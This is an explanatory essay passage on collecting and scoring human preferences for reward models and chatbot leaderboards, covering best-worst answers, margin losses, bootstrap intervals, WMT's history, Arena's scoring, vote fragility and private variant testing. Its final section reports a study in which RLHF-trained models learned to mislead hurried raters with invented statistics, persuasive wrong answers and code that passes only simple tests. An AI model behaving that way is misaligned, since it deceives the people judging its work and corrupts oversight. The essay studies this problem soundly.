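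Choosing a different loss may not matter much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared several reward models built from the same 27-billion-parameter language model. Every model with a modified loss had a lower average score across seven benchmarks than an earlier model from the same developers. The comparison covers only one family of models, and the paper cautions against generalising from it.

Like the Bradley–Terry formula, all these losses leave the absolute level of the scores undetermined for each prompt separately. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the finished model's scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with responses written by their raters. This fixes the average level, but it doesn't make a score of 2 on one prompt equivalent to a score of 2 on another.

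Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Punchline*, deal with this limitation by avoiding comparisons between prompts. They trained a reward model to judge how funny memes are, and compared only memes with the same base image. They used a pairwise loss to train the model to predict which of two memes people would find funnier, then ranked the memes in each group by their expected number of wins.

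### Keeping only the best and the worst

Some developers ask raters a best–worst question but use only one of the comparisons that the answer implies. For the image generator in the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), raters saw several images for one prompt and picked the best and the worst. These two became the chosen and rejected images in a single pair for direct preference optimisation. Raters could also say that all the images were unsatisfactory.

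With four images, this keeps one of the five pairs the rater settled. If the loss treats it as an ordinary comparison, it uses at most 1 of the answer's 3.58 bits. The rater looked at all four images, but the system never learns that the middle two were worse than the best and better than the worst. The pair it keeps is usually the easiest. In the example with three outputs, keeping only A over C cut the training signal on A from 0.299 to 0.119, because the model already predicted that A would beat C.

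Selecting the extremes also inflates the distances between scores. Under the maximum-difference model, when A and D are the two extremes, the odds that A is the best one are the square of the ordinary Bradley–Terry odds. Two outputs whose utilities differ by 1 should split 73 to 27 in direct comparisons, but they split 88 to 12 among the pairs that this procedure keeps. A reward model that treats these pairs as ordinary comparisons will learn score gaps twice as large as the gaps in utility. The order of the scores doesn't change, and dividing them all by two would correct the distances.

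The case for discarding the middle is that the remaining labels are cleaner. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar approach that used scores instead of comparisons. People scored six images per prompt from 1 to 5. To get pairs with a clear difference, the developers discarded every image that scored 3, then paired images that scored 4 or 5 with images that scored 1 or 2.

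Stiennon and colleagues found that, for summaries, raters' low-confidence answers improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but leaving them out made it worse. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. A system that already produces good outputs also needs a reward model that can distinguish good from slightly better, and pairs of the best and worst outputs provide few examples of such small differences.

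One compromise is a common practice Lambert describes, in which developers pair the highest-rated output with a randomly chosen lower one, so the middle outputs appear in some of the pairs. With best–worst answers, a developer could instead keep all five settled pairs and process them together as Ouyang and colleagues did, without using any more rater time.

### Recovering the strength of a preference

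A developer can ask raters how strongly they prefer one output to another. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". The resulting reward models predicted the winner most accurately when raters had called it "significantly better", and less accurately as the outputs became more similar. So the grades contain information, but Lambert notes that some developers have collected them and then trained only on which output won.

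One way to use the grade is to add a margin, *m*, to the pairwise loss:

loss = ln (1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁻ᵐ⁾)

The loss now treats a gap of *m* as a tie, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until the gap is well above *m*. Suppose the scores are 2 and 1 and the rater called the first output significantly better. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31. With a margin of 2, it is 1.31, and the push on each score rises from 0.27 to 0.73. Another way to use the grade is to multiply the ordinary loss by it. A grade of 2 then has the same effect as a second rater giving the same answer.

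Both methods need a number for each grade, and raters use grades as inconsistently as they use marks. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by comparing preferences instead of grading them. They cite the reliability of best–worst scaling as a reason to think this will work better.

The annotator sees two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and says which is stronger. If it is the first, then a − b should be larger than c − d. The training procedure uses c − d as the margin for the pair A and B:

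loss = ln (1 + e⁻⁽⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾⁻⁽ᶜ⁻ᵈ⁾⁾)

Training treats c − d as a fixed number in this step. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference, which would make c − d negative. Chittepu and colleagues also cap the margin and calculate it with a slowly changing copy of the model to keep it stable. The two preferences can concern different prompts, which gives the model some information about how gaps on one prompt compare with gaps on another.

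They tested two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. The random method pairs them at random, so strong preferences appear more often as the stronger of the two. The iterative method compares each preference with two weaker ones, which gives weak preferences equal representation. They applied the loss to direct preference optimisation with a small Llama model. In the main test, the labels came from scores that language models gave responses in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. In a smaller test with 5,000 preferences, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences directly.

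| Method | Accuracy on new pairs, main test | Win rate, main test | Win rate, smaller test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2% | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Margin from the scores | 71.9% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Loss multiplied by the score difference | 72.1% | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Preference over preferences, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 62.2% |
| Preference over preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 57.8% | – |

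The win rate is how often a larger reward model scored the trained system's output higher than the output of a system trained without a margin. The iterative version was much better than the random version at predicting which of two outputs would win, but its own outputs were worse. Chittepu and colleagues found that it predicted more of the weak preferences correctly but fewer of the strong ones.

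In the main test, the random version scored 62.4% against 61.3% for ordinary margins, a difference about the size of the reported uncertainty. Its five-point lead in the smaller test is more convincing. But the larger reward model was itself trained on UltraFeedback, and in a check it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of prompts. Multiplying the loss did poorly here, although Chittepu and colleagues report that the developers who proposed it had found it better than a margin.

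No human rater took part, so the study doesn't show whether people can compare preferences reliably or how much rater time this would take. A rater who hasn't yet judged the two pairs has to read four outputs and up to two prompts to give one yes-or-no answer, which yields 0.25 bits per output read. If she has just judged both pairs, she needs only a few more seconds to say which choice was clearer. The three answers together yield up to 0.75 bits per output, still less than the 0.90 from a best–worst question about four outputs. The extra question is therefore most attractive when developers already collect pairs.

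### What developers do now

Reward models are still usually trained on pairs, even when raters answer a different kind of question. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video, calls pairwise comparison the dominant approach but criticises it for making raters break ties between similar outputs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pairwise comparison as simple but likely to hide how strong a preference is. Another textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), also covers losses for whole lists and for individual ratings.

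Developers still differ in what they ask raters to do. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that processes images and text, for which people compared several responses on a five-point scale. Software had first filtered the responses for similarity, which reduces the problem of near-copies, and balanced their lengths. Reward models had also ranked the responses to guide the raters.

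The developers say giving raters a suggested ranking made the work faster and the judgements more consistent and objective. It probably did save time, but consistency is weaker evidence of quality here, because two raters who start from the same suggestion will agree more often even if it is wrong. A developer could check for this effect by hiding the suggestion for some sets and comparing the answers.

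The division of labour between people and AI has changed more than the format. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a set of reward models trained on 26 million pairs, which its developers selected from a collection of 40 million. Human judgement entered mainly through a much smaller set:

1. People checked a set of pairs under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and AI tools, but had to make the final decision themselves.
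2. The developers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, then tested it on the pairs that people had checked.
3. A program looked for unchecked pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
4. Language models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The process then returned to step 2.

After eight rounds, the developers had about a million pairs. In a second stage, they used the best reward model from these rounds and another trained only on human-checked data to help select and label pairs from the rest of the collection, without new human judgements. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

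The developers used comparisons partly because they couldn't enforce one marking standard across both people and language models. Their approach makes efficient use of limited rater time by directing it to cases that are difficult for the model. But an error in the human-checked set can spread to a very large number of labels. If the human raters shared a preference for longer answers, for example, the language models could learn that preference from the examples they provided.

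Other developers combine existing human judgements with artificial pairs. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) was trained on 82,000 pairs, including the public dataset HelpSteer3, which records preferences from −3 to 3. Its developers added pairs in which a stronger model wrote the bad response and a weaker model wrote the good one. These pairs keep the reward model from simply learning to recognise the stronger model's style. But the Seed1.5-VL report warns that reward models trained on deliberately inserted errors often learn the pattern of the edits and do poorly on ordinary responses.

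Human comparisons also stay in use for years. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) trained on a collection that includes human preferences published by Anthropic in 2022. Some research uses no raters. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a large reward model labeled 300,000 pairs. That is a reasonable way to study how training changes as the dataset grows, but it gives no information about rater time.

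The popularity of pairs is weak evidence that they make the best use of raters, since public datasets and standard software already use them and language models can label them cheaply. No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical reward models on best–worst and pairwise answers collected in the same amount of rater time. Such a study would give two similar groups of raters the same prompts and number of hours, train a copy of the same model on each group's answers, and test both copies on new comparisons by other people. It should include both short and long outputs.

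## How far the resulting ranking can be trusted

A ranking is precise if chance has had little effect on it, so more answers of the same kind would hardly change it. It is repeatable if other raters, on another day and with other prompts, would produce much the same order. It is valid if the order reflects the quality that the developer wanted to measure. One rater who answers 5,000 questions can produce a very precise ranking based on her own taste that nobody else would reproduce. A hundred raters who always pick the longer output produce a precise and repeatable ranking, but it is not valid if the developer wanted to measure something other than length.

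### How many comparisons precision takes

When two systems are close, the 95% interval around an observed win rate extends a distance *d* on either side, and the number of independent comparisons it takes is

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / d²

To tell a 55% win rate from 50%, *d* has to be 5 percentage points, which takes about 384 comparisons. Telling 60% from 50% takes about 96. These sample sizes give only about a 50% chance of a clear result. For example, a system that truly wins 55% of the time will win less than that in about half of all samples of 384, and the interval will then include 50%. The last column gives the number of comparisons needed for an 80% chance of a clear result.

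| True win rate | Interval just excludes 50% | 80% chance of excluding 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96 | 194 |
| 55% | 384 | 783 |
| 51% | 9,604 | about 19,600 |

At the lawyers' median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, 783 comparisons would take about 25 hours. Establishing small differences between good systems therefore takes a lot of rater time, whichever scoring method the analyst uses.

### Five pairs from one answer

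The formula counts independent comparisons, but the five pairs implied by a best–worst answer are not independent. When four outputs are equally good and raters guess, a given output is chosen as best in a quarter of the answers, for a net of three wins, and as worst in another quarter, for a net of three losses. In the other half it beats one output and loses to one, for a net of zero. Its net wins per answer therefore have a variance of 4.5. Treating the pairs as independent would understate this variance as 2.5, the average number of settled pairs that include the output.

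The true variance is 1.8 times the estimated variance, so the true standard error is 1.34 times the estimated one. A nominal 95% interval will therefore contain the true value only about 86% of the time.

Resampling, also known as the bootstrap, corrects this without any formula for the correlation:

1. List the answers, keeping both picks from a set together as one entry.
2. Draw entries at random until the new list is as long as the original. Put each entry back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
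3. Expand the drawn answers into pairs, fit the model and record the scores.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded scores forms the interval.

Answers from one rater also resemble each other because they reflect the same tastes. Suppose 20 raters give 50 answers each, and the correlation between answers from the same rater is only 0.05. The 1,000 answers then give about as much information as 290 independent ones. To account for this, the analyst should draw whole raters in step 2, with all their answers. This needs a fair number of raters, and the five per method in Popp and colleagues' experiment would be too few. To find out whether A beats B, the analyst should record the difference between their scores in each round, since their separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

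### Machine translation tried it first

Machine translation researchers dealt with these problems long before chatbots. For most of the decade up to 2016, raters at WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, ranked five translations of the same sentence, with ties allowed. The organisers then split each ranking into ten pairs. If the five translations are equally good and nobody declares a tie, the variance in each translation's number of wins is twice what ten independent pairs would give.

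The organisers changed their scoring several times. An early score was the share of comparisons in which a system beat or tied with its rival, which critics said rewarded ties. Leaving out ties fixed this, but a system could still score higher by being compared with weak opponents. In 2013 they switched to a system's average chance of beating each of the others, a Borda score. A year later they moved to TrueSkill, a Bayesian method of the same type as K-Sort Arena's. They also resampled the judgements and published clusters of systems they couldn't separate.

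In 2017 WMT replaced ranking with direct assessment, in which a rater marks one translation at a time on a slider from 0 to 100. The organisers adjusted for strict and generous raters by subtracting each rater's average from their marks and dividing by the spread of those marks. One attraction was that the work grows in proportion to the number of systems, while the number of possible pairs grows with the square of that number. By 2024 raters using the main method highlighted the errors in a translation, graded each as minor or major, and then gave an overall score.

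WMT's experience is evidence against using comparisons for translation, where a rater can check each sentence against the original and point to errors. It is weaker evidence against using them for open-ended requests, which have no original to check against.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) kept pairwise votes instead. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Arena fitted the Bradley–Terry model to them. Arena counted each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss. It then converted the utilities to a chess-like scale and shifted them so that one reference model, Mixtral 8x7B, scored 1,114. On this scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

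According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the fit now also gives less weight to battles that appear often. Without that correction, if voters disagree, the order could depend on how often the site shows each pair, as the earlier Borda results showed. Reweighting widens the intervals, but this is an acceptable tradeoff.

Some researchers doubt the Bradley–Terry model itself. A study reported by the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across the AI models, and that Glicko, a rating system from competitive gaming, was more consistent. The main worry is that a new model can look stronger than it is after a few lucky wins. Showing an interval that reflects the number of votes reduces much of that risk, if readers take the interval into account.

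The published intervals look about right. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reproduces the text leaderboard for 9–15 November 2026, on which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes. Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1522 ± 5 from 20,779 votes. If both models in every comparison were equally likely to win, the margin would be about ± 680 / √votes points, which gives ± 10.4 for Carbon and ± 4.7 for Argon.

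A 4-point lead on this scale corresponds to a win rate of 50.6%, a difference most users would never notice. Confirming the lead with direct comparisons alone would take about 29,000 votes.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination of votes is impossible, so their program estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the votes with the largest effect, and fits the scores again to check that the order changes. Because of this check, every reversal it reports is real, but it can miss rankings that removing a few votes would change.

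In historical Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes changed the top-ranked model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview, which had been second. Both votes were losses for GPT-4-1106-preview, one to the model in 43rd place and the other to the model in 45th.

| Data | Who judged | Votes or games removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA) | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
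| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Upsets matter most because a vote pulls on a score by the gap between the result and the statistical model's prediction. Losing an even contest pulls the loser down by 0.5 units, while losing one it had a 95% chance of winning pulls it down by 0.95. Even so, two votes can't move a well-tested model far. For a model with 5,000 fairly informative battles, removing two such upsets would raise its score by about a third of a point.

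So I read the result mainly as proof that the top two were tied. A fresh set of votes could have put either one first. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, makes a similar point in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, saying that a lead that depends on two or three votes is no reason to expect the leader to do better in use. Intervals did not remove the problem entirely, because Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where the intervals showed a single leader but removing a small share of votes ended its sole lead.

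MT-bench's rankings were much harder to overturn. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it used 80 carefully written questions and expert raters. Wider gaps between scores may also explain part of the difference, since MT-bench compared only six models and they found that rankings are harder to overturn when scores are further apart. They advise leaderboards to ask voters how confident they are, choose prompts that separate good models, and check the quality of votes.

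People can also manipulate a ranking deliberately. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top ranks.

### Private variants and unequal exposure

More votes don't help if developers can choose which results the public sees. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on about 2 million battles and 243 models and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions on Chatbot Arena. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 over three months. A company could publish the best version without disclosing the others. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the leaderboard's operators have a stake in its reputation.

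Picking the highest of several scores tends to select one that is too high by luck. Suppose ten identical variants each have 1,000 votes, which gives each score a standard error of about 11 points. The highest score will on average be 17 points too high, which is more than the gap between third and tenth place in November 2026.

Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about how large this effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated variants of differing quality and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points from 20. The 100-point gain requires variants whose scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while the 50-point gain requires only about 27. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing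 as new votes arrive. My rough calculation gives 14 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, so Arena's figure is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone.

Real variants differ in quality, so the winner ranks first partly by luck and partly because it is better. Arena considers finding the better variant a service to everyone. That is reasonable if votes measure what users need, but a company that tests 27 versions may also be finding the one that Arena's voters like best.

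Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the intervals overlapped, and it is right that nothing had malfunctioned. Given the published intervals, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time. But a company that published only the higher-scoring copy would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

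Another complaint was that visitors saw some companies' models much more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while the highest share for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. More battles give a model's score a narrower interval and give its company more user prompts to learn from. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

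The two sides also disagreed about the share of data that went to open models, mostly because they counted differently. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9%. In the paper, fully open-source models received 8.9% and models with only their weights published received 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data to see whether the data helps. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test has only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The experiment still shows that a model can learn to do well on Arena's type of prompt, and the gains on other tasks were limited.

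Meta had already submitted a customised version of Llama 4, optimised for human preference. The ordinary version did much worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised.

### What changed by 2026

Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, date from 30 April 2026 and address some of these criticisms. Any company may test several unreleased versions, subject to capacity. If the company later releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes. Arena also publicly lists models that no longer take part in battles, whereas Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that the site had dropped without notice. A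 company that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

The rules don't require every score to be published, which was the critics' first demand, so a company can still withdraw an unreleased version and keep its results private. New votes reduce the effect of luck on the chosen version's score only gradually. If a score combines 3,000 votes from before the choice with 3,000 from after it, half of the original luck remains.

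According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, Arena has also offered AutoEval scores since July 2026. These come from reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. A new model can be scored immediately, without waiting for votes, but the scores can only reflect the preferences the reward models learned, including the mistaken ones.

### Ranges instead of ranks

A single rank hides all this uncertainty, so Arena now publishes a range beside it. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. For the leaders in November 2026, counting only the top ten and using the rounded scores, this gives:

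| Model | Score | Interval | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 | 1516–1536 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 | 1517–1527 | 1–2 |
| Muse Wonder | 1511 | 1505–1517 | 1–7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 1501–1513 | 3–9 |

Argon has the lower score but the narrower range, because it has about five times as many votes.

Arena cautiously treats two models as tied if their ranges overlap. Carbon, for example, leads Muse Wonder by 15 points. If their errors are independent, the 95% interval for that difference extends about 12 points either way, so the lead is probably real. Some caution is still sensible, because ten models form 45 pairs, and testing each pair at the 95% level would occasionally produce a false lead.

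In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues construct ranges from a few human comparisons and many AI ones. An AI judge compares outputs across a large collection, and people also judge a small part of it. The overlap shows how far the AI judge departs from human preferences. Suppose the AI judge gives a model a 62% win rate in the large collection. On the comparisons that people also judged, the AI judge gives the model 60% and people give it 55%. Subtracting this 5-point difference from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 57%.

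The method then computes a region that contains the true win rates of all the models at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It places one model above another only if the first has a higher win rate throughout that region. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models placed above it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number placed below it. With enough data, the true ranks of all the models fall within these ranges at once with at least the chosen probability.

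How much human time this saves depends on how closely the AI judge agrees with people. The program can give the AI judge's choices less weight when they predict human choices poorly. Suppose people and the AI judge each choose each side half the time and agree on 80% of comparisons. Even with unlimited AI comparisons, each human comparison gives only as much information as about 1.6 human comparisons would without the AI judge. With 90% agreement, the figure is 2.8.

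Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on 12 models, using Chatbot Arena comparisons that people and three AI judges had all decided. Ranges based only on AI judgements often conflicted with human preferences. Ranges that combined human and AI judgements were more likely to contain the human ranking, which is a strong reason to collect at least some human comparisons. The "true" ranking here is the one that an unlimited number of similar voters would produce. Ranges of this kind don't allow for voters who are all mistaken, and they don't show differences between groups, such as the age differences in model preference that HUMAINE found.

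### When hurried raters agree on the wrong answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on shared mistakes. The researchers trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, then tested whether people could still tell right answers from wrong ones. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its answer. The raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

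For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
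|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but raters approved their answers more often. The trained models invented convincing statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' simple tests. Raters spent at least as much time checking as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases and slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

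Raters had three minutes for passages of about 3,750 words, so reading one in full would have required 1,250 words a minute, five times a normal speed. Wen and colleagues did not test longer limits, so they can't say how much of the error came from hurry. The first reward model was trained on judgments made without a time limit, and it still led to misleading answers. More time may help, but this result suggests that it would not eliminate the problem.

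The figures are outdated, since both language models had only 7 billion parameters. The raters also judged single answers as right or wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparing answers would have protected them. If both answers are wrong, raters can't choose between them on accuracy and could easily pick the more persuasive one.

Adding raters makes a wrong result of this kind look more certain. If 65% of hurried raters would approve a particular wrong answer, a majority of 101 raters will approve it 99.9% of the time. Resampling those raters would give a narrow interval, and a second group of hurried raters would give the same result.

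Detecting shared errors takes information from outside the votes. Arena has begun to collect some. Its factuality measure extracts claims from the responses and checks them, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*. Arena can also adjust for style. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code for the leaderboard, includes a version of the Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for features of the responses. If length is one of the features, the model estimates how much voters favour longer responses and removes that advantage from the scores. This works only for features that somebody has measured, and it removes too much if the longer answers were better because they said more.

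A developer with its own raters can test directly whether rushing affected the ranking. It can send a random tenth of the comparisons, including some outputs with known errors, to a second group that has four times as long to decide. This adds 40% to the total rater time. If the slower group ranks the outputs differently and catches more of the errors, haste probably affected the original ranking, even if that ranking's intervals are narrow.
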